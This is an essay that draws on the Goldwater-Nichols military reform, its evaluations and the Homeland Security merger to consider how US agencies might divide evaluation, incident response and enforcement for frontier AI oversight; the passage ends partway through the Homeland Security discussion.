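# Dividing oversight of frontier AI among government agencies: lessons from the Goldwater-Nichols military reform

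## Divided authority and what the Goldwater-Nichols Act changed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government that wants to oversee them has to decide which agency does what, and in the United States several agencies already do part of this work. The American armed forces once had a similar problem. Congress tried to solve it with the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986, named after Senator Barry Goldwater and Representative William Nichols. Its aim was jointness, meaning that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps would plan, train and fight under common command instead of separately. Reformers have since tried to apply the idea to relations between whole agencies.

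Authority is fragmented when several bodies each hold part of the power needed for a task and none is accountable for the whole. This tends to create gaps, where nobody holds a needed power, and overlaps, where two or more bodies hold the same one. An overlap can be useful, because a second agency may catch what the first one missed. It does harm when two bodies give contradictory orders, or when each assumes that the other is dealing with the matter.

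Oversight of frontier models involves three jobs. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, before or after release. Incident response means receiving reports of AI-related harm or near-harm, containing the damage and finding the cause. Enforcement means ordering a developer to act or stop, and penalising it for violations. The jobs require different skills, which is a good reason to give them to different agencies, but each depends on the others. Suppose one agency finds that a model can break into well-defended networks but has no power to delay its release. A second agency has that power but no staff who can judge the test results. A third receives the first report of an attack but has never seen those results. Each agency may have done its own job properly, yet nobody is responsible for the outcome. In the early 1980s, the Pentagon faced the same problem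 of how to keep specialised organisations while making someone responsible for what they do together.

### The Pentagon before 1986

The United States fought the Second World War with a War Department and a separate Navy Department. The National Security Act of 1947 placed a Secretary of Defense above them but gave him few powers and a small staff. President Eisenhower later called the result "little more than a weak confederation of sovereign military units". James Locher quotes the remark in *Has It Worked?* (2001). Locher led the Senate staff work on the 1986 law, so he is not a neutral source, but his account of the old system's defects agrees with most others.

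Military advice came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee made up of the heads of the four services and a Chairman. They advised the President and the Secretary of Defense as a body and, as they had since World War II, sought unanimity before giving advice. When the wartime chiefs discussed moving steel from battleships to convoy escorts and landing craft, Admiral Ernest King of the Navy disagreed with his three colleagues. He said that the Joint Chiefs did not vote on matters that affected the Navy's interests.

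The habit lasted for decades after King's death, and the Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016) explains why it produced poor advice. Each service chief had to promote the interests of one service while advising impartially on all of them, and usually put that service first. The Chairman had no deputy and no separate staff. Officers on the Joint Staff, which drafted the committee's papers, reported to all five chiefs, so any service could stop a proposal long before it reached the top. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, described the resulting advice as "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded".

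Commanders in the field had a different complaint, that they had less authority in practice than in law. A combatant command directs forces from all services in one region or for one function, and a 1958 law had given its head full operational command of them. In practice, each head worked through component commanders, one for every service, who depended on their own service for people, money and equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (2011) reprints an estimate by General David Jones, a former air commander in Europe, that the Air Force chief of staff had nine times as much influence over that post as the regional commander did. The Pentagon directive that implemented the 1958 law also contradicted it. The law left the Joint Chiefs out of the chain of command, but the directive ran the chain through them.

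Officers also had career reasons to put their own service first. Joint duty is a posting outside an officer's own service that counts toward promotion. In the mid-1980s, such a posting was known in the Navy as the "kiss of death". Marine General George Crist, who headed Central Command, told Congress that not one officer had volunteered for any of the thousand posts at its headquarters. Officers expected their own service to watch them for disloyalty while they were away, and they left joint posts as soon as they could.

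Three operations turned these complaints into a political issue. In April 1980 the United States sent a force to rescue 53 American hostages in Tehran. Six of its eight helicopters reached Desert One, the meeting point in the Iranian desert, but one of the six could not continue, and the mission ended there. As the force withdrew, a helicopter struck a transport aircraft and eight servicemen died. A better chain of command would not have fixed the helicopters, but the way the units worked together is stronger evidence of organisational problems. During six months of preparation they trained separately. They first met in the desert, where they had four commanders, incompatible radios and no agreed plan. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser, later testified that every service had wanted to take part and that this had shaped the force.

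In October 1983 a bomb killed 241 American servicemen at the Marine barracks in Beirut. The Marines were formally under US European Command, but its deputy commander, General Smith, said they actually worked for the Navy's headquarters in Europe. On training against terrorism, he said, European Command could advise, "but no more". Investigators also found 31 units in Beirut that reported straight to the Pentagon; according to Locher, European Command had not known they were there. Two chains of command covered the same troops, and the commander nominally responsible for them lacked the power to improve their protection.

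The invasion of Grenada, also in 1983, succeeded but embarrassed the services. Army units could not reach Navy ships by radio to arrange air support, because each service had bought equipment to suit its own needs and nobody had made sure it was compatible. Some officers flew to the USS Guam to resolve the problem and borrowed a Navy radio, but back on the island they found they lacked the codes to use it. Another officer reportedly used a calling card to phone Fort Bragg from a pay phone. Navy aircraft mistakenly hit an Army brigade headquarters and wounded 17 soldiers.

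### How the law passed

On 3 February 1982 General Jones, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a few months from retirement, appeared before the House Armed Services Committee to discuss the budget, but instead told members that money and weapons were not enough and that the military was not adequately organised. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, was testifying at the same session and had not expected anything so sweeping. Jones proposed to begin by asking the other chiefs to agree to changes unanimously. This was unlikely to work, because any chief could veto the proposal to remove his veto.

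The heads of the Army and the Air Force supported reform, while those of the Navy and the Marine Corps opposed it. The supporters then retired, and by the summer of 1983 all five Joint Chiefs were opposed. Weinberger cared more about rearmament and saw no organisational problem to solve. John Lehman, the Navy Secretary, warned of "a Prussian-style general staff". Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former Chairman, raised a perhaps more interesting objection, that a Chairman already had "all the authority he is willing to take". If he was right, the fault lay with timid Chairmen, and no statute would fix it. The record since 1958 counts against Moorer, since even Eisenhower, a celebrated general who was also president, had failed to make the services comply.

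Congress also had reasons to resist reform, since members with bases and shipyards in their districts could bargain more easily with four separate services than with one strong Secretary. The House nevertheless passed a first bill in August 1982. The Senate held out until 1985, when Goldwater became chairman of its Armed Services Committee and joined forces with Sam Nunn, the senior Democrat. They put Locher in charge of a staff study, which the committee published on 16 October 1985 as *Defense Organization* (1985). The 645-page study included a proposal to replace the Joint Chiefs with a council of senior officers on their last posting before retirement. Nunn had planned to include such ideas so that the actual bill would look mild by comparison. The Pentagon replied within days that it saw no need for "drastic, fundamental changes", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1985).

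In July 1985 President Reagan appointed a commission on defence management under David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defense. Most of its work concerned procurement, but it also recommended a stronger Chairman and stronger field commanders, much as Goldwater and Nunn did. Reagan cited the commission in a radio address on 5 April 1986 and, despite Weinberger's objections, urged Congress to approve reorganisation.

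On the evening before the Senate committee began to draft its bill, most of the chiefs were still attacking the plan to Goldwater's and Nunn's faces. The next morning eight letters arrived from military leaders, seven of them hostile. Accounts of the committee's vote in March differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a vote of 14 to zero, while the Congressional Research Service says the bill passed by a single vote. The unanimous figure fits better with the full Senate's vote of 95 to none for the bill on 7 May and the House's vote of 406 to 4 for its own version on 5 August. Negotiators from the two chambers merged the texts by 11 September. Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Signing the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986*, thanked Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs, among others, for their "patience and perseverance".

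By June 1987, all the service chiefs who had resisted the law had finished their terms. Federal News Network (2015) suggests this may be one reason resistance faded so fast, because the new chiefs had never held the powers their predecessors lost.

### The provisions

In the first change, Congress made the Chairman alone the principal military adviser to the President, the National Security Council and the Secretary of Defense. Before 1986, the five chiefs had held that duty jointly. The Chairman consults the other chiefs where that seems appropriate but does not need their agreement. A chief who disagrees may submit a separate opinion, which the Chairman must present at the same time as the official advice, under procedures that keep dissent from causing undue delay. Because a service chief could no longer block advice, there was no reason to dilute a paper until nobody objected, and civilian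 leaders could expect a clear position along with any disagreement.

The act also put the Joint Staff under the Chairman's direction. Congress capped the staff at 1,627 people and kept an existing ban on its acting as a general staff for all the armed forces, which partly addressed Lehman's objection. The Chairman's role is similarly limited, since it outranks every other officer's but carries no command over them.

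Before the Act, the Chairman was the only member of the Joint Chiefs without a deputy. The Act created a Vice Chairman, who ranks second among all officers and takes over when the Chairman is absent or the post is vacant. The two must come from different services, except during short transitions. A candidate for Vice Chairman needs formal qualifications in joint work and at least one joint posting as a general or admiral, unless the President waives the requirement. Congress thereby made it harder for a single service to dominate the top posts, and ensured that the stand-in would share the Chairman's outlook rather than that of a service chief with troops and budgets to defend.

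Unless the President directs otherwise, the chain of command now runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and from the Secretary to the combatant commander. This removes the old ambiguity about the Joint Chiefs. The President can send communications through the Chairman, who gains no power of command by passing them on. Congress also required the services to assign their forces to the combatant commands, except those that carry out a service's own functions, such as recruiting, supply and training. Forces that operate in a commander's region come under that commander unless the Secretary decides differently, and only the Secretary can authorise a transfer out of a command. These rules were meant to end the behaviour seen with the 31 units in Beirut, and under them a service could no longer run its own operation inside a combatant commander's region.

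A clear line to the commander would have meant little if the commander could not make subordinates obey, and here the drafting is worth a close look. The 1958 law had relied on the phrase "full operational command", and the services had emptied it of content. The negotiators in 1986 concluded that neither this phrase nor the plain word "command", as the Pentagon then used them, described what a commander needed. They avoided both and listed the functions one by one. A combatant commander may:

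- give authoritative direction on all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics;
- set the chain of command within the command, organise its forces and employ them;
- approve or refuse candidates for subordinate commands and for the headquarters staff, unless the Secretary overrides the refusal;
- suspend any officer in the command from duty, and convene courts-martial.

The commander also sends an evaluation of every directly subordinate commander to that officer's own service and to the Chairman. The negotiators wanted subordinates to see the combatant commander, not their service's headquarters, as their superior. The services kept most of the sources of influence that Jones had described, since they still recruited, trained and equipped the forces. To counter that influence, Congress required the Secretary to include a separate proposal for the commands in the annual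 defence budget. The proposal can cover joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations. A commander who finds the available authority insufficient must also promptly tell the Secretary.

The last dispute was over joint duty. According to Locher, the services understood that little would change, whatever laws Congress passed, if they kept absolute control of promotions and assignments. Before the Act, officers could reach the top without ever serving outside their own service, and prudent officers tried to do so. Afterwards, no officer could become a brigadier general or a rear admiral (lower half) without having served in a joint duty assignment. Training courses and posts inside an officer's own military department do not count. Joint tours had to last three and a half years for most officers and three years for generals and admirals, which, at least on paper, stopped officers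 from leaving them quickly.

The exceptions are fairly generous. The Secretary can waive the requirement case by case for doctors, chaplains, military lawyers and officers whose promotion is based on scientific or technical skill. A broader waiver, "for the good of the service", requires the officer's first posting as a general or admiral to be a joint one. A temporary exception for officers with comparable earlier experience ran until January 1992.

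Such a requirement could have filled joint posts with people who served their time and left. Congress therefore also regulated the rewards, so that ambitious officers would seek out jobs they had avoided. Officers on the Joint Staff, as a group, were to be promoted at a rate no lower than that of their peers at their own service's headquarters, and the Secretary had to report the figures to Congress at least every six months. The Chairman picked an officer in a joint post to sit on each promotion board that considered joint officers, although this requirement could be waived for the Marine Corps. He also reviewed the boards' results. At least 1,000 posts were to be reserved for officers with a new "joint specialty", which required joint education and a full joint tour.

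The Goldwater-Nichols Act changed command authority, military advice and officers' careers together, and probably none of these changes would have lasted without the others. In 1958, Congress had strengthened the field commanders on paper but left promotions with the services, which carried on as before. A Chairman who gave advice in his own right but relied on reluctant staff officers, worried about their next postings in their own services, would probably have done little better.

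Everyone the Act affected worked in one department, a fact that its admirers in other fields can easily overlook. According to the report that accompanied the law, the Secretary of Defense held "sole and ultimate power" within the department on any matter on which the Secretary chose to act. If the Chairman and a service disagreed about a promotion list, the Secretary had to resolve the dispute, and if a commander's powers proved too weak, the Secretary could extend them. Agencies in different departments have no such common superior below the President. A law that gave them a shared chain of command, or required a posting at one agency for promotion at another, would first have to establish who resolves their disputes.

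## Whether the Act worked, according to its evaluators

The Act achieved only part of what Congress wanted, even inside one department where a Secretary could settle any dispute. Most evaluators agree that it clarified command in the field and improved military advice. Most also agree that it did little for strategy or procurement and did not stop headquarters from growing. They disagree about what the services lost in exchange. The evidence for the popular belief that the Act won the 1991 Gulf War is weak.

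### The graders and their methods

Congress wrote eight purposes into the Act, and evaluators have used them as a checklist ever since. General John Shalikashvili, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, graded the Act against them at its tenth-anniversary symposium in December 1996. *Shalikashvili Grades Goldwater-Nichols Progress* (Roberts, 1996) counts four A's, six B's and one C. The A's were for military advice, the combatant commanders' responsibilities, their authority, and joint doctrine (the shared manuals on how the services fight together). Civilian authority, strategy, the use of resources, education, training and the assessment of readiness got B's. The C must be for managing joint officers, which Shalikashvili himself placed between a B and a C. The Act had made his own office far more powerful, and he offered opinions more than figures.

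Locher had helped create the law, but the grades he gave it in 2001 were harsher. He split the last purpose in two, making nine subjects to grade, and relied on his own experience and the testimony of secretaries and commanders. He gave four subjects an A and two a D.

*Grading Goldwater-Nichols at Forty Years; Has it Worked?* (Wills 2024) covers the same nine subjects but gives no letter grades. Steven Wills is the "Navalist" at the Center for Maritime Strategy, a sea-power think tank, and the Navy had fought the Act from the start. He judged the Act mainly by the outcomes of America's later wars and weapons programmes.

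| Subject | Shalikashvili, 1996 | Locher, 2001 | Wills, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian authority | High B | B-minus | Never in doubt before 1986; Congress should now reassert itself |
| Military advice | A | A | Improvement unclear |
| Commanders' responsibilities | A | A | Arguably improved |
| Commanders' authority | A | A | Regional focus no longer fits great-power rivalry |
| Strategy and contingency planning | Very high B | C | Some successes, several clear failures |
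| Use of resources | B | D | Problems unsolved, perhaps worse |
| Joint officers | Between B and C | C+ | More joint experience, fewer chances to lead |
| Military operations | A for doctrine; B for education, training and readiness | A | Limited, short-term success |
| Management and administration | No separate grade | D | More bureaucracy, no cheaper procurement |

*Unification of the United States Armed Forces* (Lovelace 1996), from the Army War College, was a more thorough check. It examined whether the Pentagon had carried out each of the Act's main provisions and whether the results matched what Congress had intended. Douglas Lovelace, a retired Army officer, knew the planning documents firsthand because he had worked on the Joint Staff. He concluded that the Pentagon had carried out most but not all of the Act. His method is good at finding provisions that were never put into practice,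 but less useful for judging whether those in force made the military fight better.

In 2016, the Congressional Research Service gathered the views of officials, officers and scholars for its thirty-year review of the Act. They generally praised the Act as a breakthrough in defence management, though some complained that it had diminished the services too much or had not gone far enough. The review is useful as a record of opinion, but it cannot show which views are right.

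Nearly everyone who has graded the Act had a stake in it, so verdicts that go against the evaluator's own interest deserve extra weight. Examples include the two D's Locher gave and Wills's conclusion, in an otherwise hostile review, that the changes to operational command "have proven effective and should remain".

### Gains in command, advice and careers

The clearest improvement was in operational command, which had broken down in Beirut. The Congressional Research Service quotes Admiral Leighton Smith, who ran operations on the Joint Staff after the Act and helped set up six joint task forces in 21 months. All six reported directly to the combatant commander. During one task force's relief mission for Kurds in northern Iraq, Smith saw none of the direct calls that Washington used to make to officers further down the chain of command. Locher suggests that the command provisions worked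 well because their drafters had a tested model, the authority that armed forces have traditionally given to unit commanders.

Lovelace thought the gain was real but smaller than Congress had planned. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Air Force's staff in Washington drew up a plan for the American response, although planning was Central Command's job and nobody there had asked for help. Combatant commanders could reject officers the services nominated but could not choose anyone else, and the services still influenced those officers' next promotions. Commanders also relied on the services to fund joint exercises.

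The evidence on military advice is mostly the opinions of the people who gave and received it. Dick Cheney, Secretary of Defense during the Gulf War, called the new advice "a significant improvement", and Locher found that most others agreed. Wills replies that Weinberger was happy with the advice he received under the old system, and that it is hard to tell bad advice from unwelcome advice. That is a fair caution about testimony in general, but Weinberger was defending the old system at the time, and both Schlesinger and General Jones had criticised it from within.

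The Act's record on joint careers is more mixed than the usual praise suggests. *A Better Way to Run a War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) reports that before the Act, fewer than 2 percent of Joint Staff officers had any earlier joint experience, and generals and admirals stayed there for only about a year. A decade after the Act, Shalikashvili reported that some officers considered the Joint Staff the best staff in the military. Lovelace found that only 45 of the 660 officers promoted to one-star rank over five years had received a waiver from the new course on working with the other services.

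Yet Shalikashvili gave this his lowest mark, because the services still needed many waivers and had trouble meeting the promotion targets for joint officers. Locher agreed that officers had become far better qualified. He credited the officers themselves, who had noticed that joint experience helped their careers, not the Pentagon, which still did not know what joint officers it needed or how to prepare them. This seems to undervalue his own law a little, since Congress had created that career incentive. Lovelace was less sure that the incentive worked, and wanted Congress to ensure that joint education and duty did not harm an officer's chances of promotion.

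### Strategy, procurement and headquarters

The Act required the President to send Congress a comprehensive national security strategy every year. Presidents sent broad statements of policy instead. Lovelace explains that this was rational because a president who commits to specific priorities has less room to bargain over the budget, and events may soon prove the document wrong. Congress never refused to accept a vague strategy. The Chairman's military strategy also became vaguer. It had been a classified text of about 50 pages that set objectives and priorities, but from 1992 it was a public document of about ten pages, written in general terms. Contingency planning, which prepares for particular wars, did better. Locher gave strategy and contingency planning together a C, but he praised the contingency plans.

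In procurement, Congress wanted the combatant commanders to state what they needed and the services to supply it. Each commander sent in a list of priorities, but the lists for the 1996–2001 programme arrived in mid-April 1994, when the services were well advanced with their own plans. The council that reviewed military requirements consisted of the Vice Chairman and the services' deputy chiefs, and Lovelace noticed that it closely resembled the old Joint Chiefs. Shalikashvili believed the council had made a key difference, while Locher thought it had "rubber-stamped the services' choices". Locher's view is easier to believe given who sat on the council, although Shalikashvili did sometimes resist the services. When the service chiefs wanted to cut funds for missile defence, he declined to endorse their letter because the combatant commanders considered missile defence a high priority.

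The Pentagon's attempts to measure the commands' readiness for their missions were even weaker. Until 1995, the commands assessed themselves. That system produced three summary reports, but two never got past a draft and the third never went to the Secretary.

Congress had also ordered cuts in headquarters staff. The Congressional Research Service reports criticism that the Act failed to curb the growth of the Secretary's office and of the defence agencies, which provide common services such as logistics and intelligence. By 2001 these agencies were spending more than the Army, and Locher described the Pentagon as "choking on bureaucracy".

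The results may have been uneven because Congress used different methods for different problems. To change command and advice, it gave powers to specific officers and removed the vetoes that others had held. For strategy and resources, it mostly ordered people to write plans, lists and assessments, without changing their incentives or who controlled the money. Priorities mattered too, since Locher admits that management was never a high priority for the drafters.

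### The Gulf War as proof

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after weeks of bombing and a ground offensive of about four days. William Perry, a later Secretary of Defense, exaggerated when he told senators that every commentary credited the new chain of command with the victory. Marquis, Dye and Kinkead (2017), in *The Advent of Jointness During the Gulf War*, collected many commentaries that did not, and argued that the coalition would have won without the Act.

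The three authors, all serving officers, point to the coalition's superiority in almost everything. Its air forces had up to 1,820 combat aircraft against about 750, and new weapons such as stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs. Its troops had benefited from a revolution in training that began in the 1970s. It also had plentiful resources, able commanders, wide international support and a limited aim. Richard Weitz, an analyst whom Marquis and colleagues cite, called the victory "over-determined", meaning that so many factors favoured it that changing any one would not have altered the result.

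This argument implies that the victory cannot prove either that the Act worked or that it was useless. Better command might have shortened the war or saved lives, and looking only at who won would not reveal those benefits.

The war was also less joint than its reputation suggests. The air planners worked in a group nicknamed the "Black Hole", the Army's planners called themselves the "Jedi Knights", and the Marines, who had poor access to both, made their own plan. Eight years after Grenada, the services still had trouble exchanging messages. Navy communications could not receive the daily list of air missions, so someone had to deliver it to the aircraft carriers by hand. Marine officers distrusted the joint process for choosing targets and gamed it by sending late changes and listing the targets they really wanted as secondary.

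The preparations for the Gulf War are better evidence for the Act than the victory as a whole, because only the preparations can be traced step by step to the statute. Before 1986, the Joint Chiefs showed completed contingency plans to no civilian except the Secretary of Defense. The Act gave the under secretary for policy a part in reviewing them, and in 1989 the under secretary told planners to pay more attention to the defence of the Arabian Peninsula. Lovelace recounts that when Iraq invaded Kuwait a year later, Central Command already had a draft plan that it could turn into a real one. Someone might have ordered the same plan without the Act.

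A fair comparison would look at similar operations from before and after 1986, or similar armed forces with and without such a reform. It would have to allow for differences in the enemy, equipment, money and time to prepare. It should measure what the Act was supposed to change, such as how many units bypassed their commander or how often troops came under friendly fire. The scorers should have no stake in the result.

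The invasion of Panama in 1989, three years after the Act, went better than the invasion of Grenada in 1983. Both were short, and in both a large American force faced a weak opponent close to home. In Panama, more than 20,000 troops struck 27 places at once under a joint headquarters with clear lines of authority. But their commanders also had a contingency plan, troops already stationed in the country and time for joint rehearsals, whereas the Grenada force landed less than two weeks after the coup that prompted the invasion. Any of these advantages could explain the difference. Mackubin Owens of the Naval War College wrote in 1996 that several other operations since the Act, including parts of those in Somalia and Bosnia, matched earlier ones "inefficiency for inefficiency".

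None of the evaluations discussed here has a comparison group. Marquis and colleagues come nearest to a fair analysis because they set out the rival causes, but they weigh them by judgement alone. They also propose that the services learned to work together properly only in the long wars after 2001, when they had to do it every day. If they are right, the Act may have made cooperation possible, but much of the later cooperation came from practice.

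### The critics' case

In the 1990s, the most serious criticism was that Congress had made the Chairman too strong. Lovelace presents this argument at length but rejects it. The historian Richard Kohn described a military that was "out of control". He quoted an unnamed senior officer who said that General Colin Powell, Chairman from 1989 to 1993, controlled discussion by giving civilian leaders only one option, his own. The strategist Edward Luttwak wrote of a collapse of civilian control, and Lehman, the former Navy Secretary, wrote of "autocracy in the Joint Staff".

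Lovelace answered that the Act required Powell to give advice and develop strategy, and that his superiors were free to refuse the advice or ask someone else. According to Powell, both presidents he served had said they were satisfied. Shalikashvili had in some respects gone further than Powell without attracting the same criticism. This is a good reply to the claim that Powell exceeded his authority, but a weaker one to the complaint about options, since a president who sees only one option may be content with it. Even Locher gave civilian authority only a B-minus, partly because the Joint Staff had become much more capable than the Secretary's own staff.

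Lovelace found that the Chairman did not always consult the other chiefs enough. The chiefs held fewer formal meetings than before, and they had no reasonable opportunity to comment on Chairman Shalikashvili's first set of programme recommendations. Lovelace wanted Congress to require the Chairman to consult the chiefs on anything that affected the services, but to leave him free to ignore their advice.

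By 2006 the complaint had reversed. Charles Link, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Chairman now spent most of his time with Pentagon civilians and served as the President's spokesman on military matters. He said the decision to invade Iraq in 2003 had rested with the Secretary of Defense and one combatant commander. The chiefs never met to approve the invasion, the size of the force or the risks. Link argued that under the old system they would have examined each question with their staffs and settled their differences before advising the Secretary.

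The statute alone can hardly explain both an overbearing Chairman and a compliant one, so the personalities of the Chairman and the Secretary must matter a good deal. But in both accounts, fewer independent military opinions reached the President. Defenders can point to the chiefs' rights to dissent and, after informing the Secretary, to go to Congress, but a chief who does not know what the Chairman is about to recommend can make little use of them.

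Wills also argues that officers now have fewer opportunities to lead in the middle of their careers, and that the Navy has lost experience as a result. Shalikashvili had seen this danger and insisted that joint skills must build on those of each service. Because promotion depends on joint duty, some officers presumably do it only to qualify, and the number of completed postings doesn't measure what they learned. In 2006 Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, then Vice Chairman, said that almost nobody in the uniformed leadership wanted to return to the old system. That is some evidence in the Act's favour, though these leaders had all made their careers under its rules.

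Wills also believes that rivalry between the services produced the best weapons of the Cold War, and that the joint bureaucracy has made procurement neither cheaper nor easier. His example of forced cooperation is the F-111, an aircraft that the Navy did not want. The F-111 shows that joint purchasing can fail, but it dates from the 1960s, so the Act cannot be to blame. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, defended the shift of power in economic terms. He said that the suppliers of military forces made the decisions before 1986, and that the Act strengthened the commanders who used those forces. He accepted that suppliers and users had to stay in balance. Speakers at the 1996 symposium, whose papers appear in Quinn's *The Goldwater-Nichols DOD Reorganization Act* (1999), expected a lasting tension between commanders who need forces ready now and services that must build the forces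 of the future.

Anyone who refuses to credit the Act with victory in the 1991 Gulf War should be equally reluctant to blame it for the defeats after 2001, which had political and local causes too. Those defeats seem to be the critics' strongest evidence. Wills considers the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq arguably as lost as Vietnam, and adds the failure to stop Houthi missile attacks in the Red Sea. On the battlefield, however, the services did work together. In the battle for the Iraqi city of Fallujah in November 2004, Marine infantry fought alongside Army armoured brigades, with aircraft from three services overhead.

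Robert Gates, who ran the Pentagon during both wars, made a more specific criticism in his memoirs, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. He said that no senior official was responsible for making sure that troops in the field got what they needed. Gates had to work outside the Pentagon's formal structures to supply them with vehicles that could survive mines. He concluded that the department was "structured to plan and prepare for war, but not to fight one". His complaint is about supply and bureaucracy, the areas the Act had changed least.

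### What Congress revised

Congress reopened the law in 2015. John McCain, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought the 1986 reform had been right to focus on the services' ability to fight together, but that the Pentagon now needed to plan against threats that spanned several regions at once. Ashton Carter, the Secretary of Defense, wanted only an update. The result was the defence authorization act for 2017, which President Obama signed on 23 December 2016. *National Security Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as the largest set of changes to national security organisation since Goldwater-Nichols. The provisions below are among those in the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

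Some of the changes repaired things that had never worked well. Congress abolished the Pentagon's four-yearly defence review and required a new strategy, set from the top, that ranks missions and threats. It also rewrote the rules for the Chairman's military strategy. It limited the Secretary's office to 3,767 civilians and detailees, and cut the number of generals or admirals on the Army and Navy headquarters staffs from 67 to 50 each. The new ceiling for the Joint Staff was 2,069, compared with 1,627 in 1986, so Congress was partly accepting growth it had once tried to prevent. Congress also ordered the Secretary to create teams that cut across the department's offices and to issue a directive on collaborative culture, evidently because thirty years under a single Secretary with legal authority over those offices had not been enough to make them cooperate.

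The critics largely won the argument on procurement, where Congress partly reversed the 1986 reforms. Those reforms had put a single under secretary in charge of acquisition. In February 2018, under the 2017 act, the successor to that office was split into one office for research and engineering and another for buying and maintaining equipment. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2016), the negotiators considered the two cultures distinct, because researchers should take risks and buyers should minimise them. The Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Reform in the FY2016-FY2018 National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs)* adds that, over three years, Congress changed the service chiefs' role in procurement and moved authority from the Secretary's office to the military departments. Carter had conceded that control of procurement might have shifted too far from the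 services.

The command provisions had become dated, and Congress adjusted them without treating them as a failure. It lengthened the Chairman's term from two years to four, starting in 2019, and told the Chairman to advise the Secretary on moving forces between combatant commands. The Senate's bill would have let the Secretary delegate to the Chairman some of the power to move scarce forces for short periods. The final law provided only for advice, which kept to the 1986 principle that the Chairman advises but does not command. Congress also made Cyber Command a full combatant command, extending the 1986 design to a new kind of warfare.

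The familiar complaints soon returned. *National Security Strategy Formulation* (Cancian, 2017) included "lowest common denominator" advice in its list of criticisms of recent strategy-making, the phrase Cheney and Shalikashvili had used for the advice of the old Joint Chiefs. The negotiators of the 2018 defence act again found that the Pentagon's business operations needed reform, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. *A Call for a New NSC-68 and Goldwater Nichols Reform* (Andres, Moseley and Stutzriem, 2025) called for another reorganisation, in the belief that the United States was failing to deter China, Russia and Iran. The Act's standing inside the military has nevertheless suffered little. *Executive Summary* (Eliason, 2026), the editor's introduction to an issue of the armed forces' journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, called it "easily the most important reform"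 of the American military in modern times.

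## What happened when the same idea was tried between agencies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress reorganised agencies from different departments, a harder task than the 1986 reform. In 2002 it merged 22 of them into a Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 it created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the spy agencies, but left most of them in their old departments. Researchers then proposed similar changes for the whole national security system, but very few of their proposals became law.

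### Twenty-two agencies in one department

Before 2003, a traveller who landed at an American airport could meet an immigration inspector from the Justice Department, a customs inspector from the Treasury and a plant inspector from the Department of Agriculture. The Coast Guard belonged to the Department of Transportation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters, was an independent agency. Nobody below the President was responsible for protecting the country at home. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created the Department of Homeland Security, gave its Secretary that responsibility, and moved the agencies' staff, money and legal powers into it. This went further than Goldwater-Nichols, which moved no organisation from one department to another.

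The Act left the agencies that knew most about terrorists outside the new department. The FBI stayed in the Justice Department and the CIA stayed independent, so the new department depended on both for much of its intelligence. In December 2002 the congressional committees that had investigated the attacks recommended that the department house a centre for combining all intelligence on terrorism, but Congress later put such a centre elsewhere.

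Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, two and a half years after most of the agencies had joined the Department of Homeland Security. Forecasters had warned of the storm days ahead, so nobody had to piece together scattered clues. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected studies of Katrina to show that operations can fail even when intelligence is nearly perfect, as he wrote in the foreword to *Intelligence Reform* (2006), a study by the Air Force officer John Bansemer published by Air University.

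The official reviews largely agreed with him. A House select committee reported in February 2006 that Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, should have declared an incident of national significance and named an official to coordinate the federal response by the Saturday before the storm. Chertoff did both on the Tuesday after it, choosing FEMA's director, Michael Brown, who had not completed the training for the role. Chertoff was the common superior of all the department's agencies, but Brown, one of its most important agency heads, later told senators that he had gone around the department during the crisis and dealt directly with the White House.

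Many emergency managers blamed the merger. They said the department had taken preparedness work away from FEMA and cared more about terrorism than about storms. The Coast Guard's record weakens this explanation, because it had moved into the same department and still rescued about 33,000 people. The 2002 Act had kept the Coast Guard whole, under a commandant who reported directly to the Secretary, and it had its own boats, helicopters and chain of command. FEMA relied on states, contractors and other federal departments for most of what it delivered. The merger may have weakened FEMA, but an agency that kept its own equipment and chain of command could evidently work well inside the new department.

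In May 2006, the Senate's homeland security committee proposed abolishing FEMA and building a stronger agency within the Department of Homeland Security. That October, Congress instead kept FEMA, returned preparedness work to it and restricted the Secretary of Homeland Security's freedom to reduce its powers. Congress also made FEMA's head the principal adviser to the President on emergency management, much as Goldwater-Nichols had done for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on military matters. These changes could not settle the federal government's relations with the states. During Katrina in 2005, Louisiana's governor had commanded the state's National Guard and turned down a White House proposal for a single commander over state and federal troops.

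The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has followed the department's management since the beginning. GAO's *DHS Management* explains that it rated the merger as high risk in 2003 because 22 agencies had to become one department and several already had major management problems. GAO later found improvements in how the department handled purchasing, technology, finance and staff. By 2025, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025), the original entry on the high-risk list covered only information technology and financial management, though GAO had just added a separate entry for federal disaster assistance. Finance was especially slow to improve, and GAO's *Financial Management Systems* (2024) reported that the department still had no comprehensive strategy for it in July 2024.

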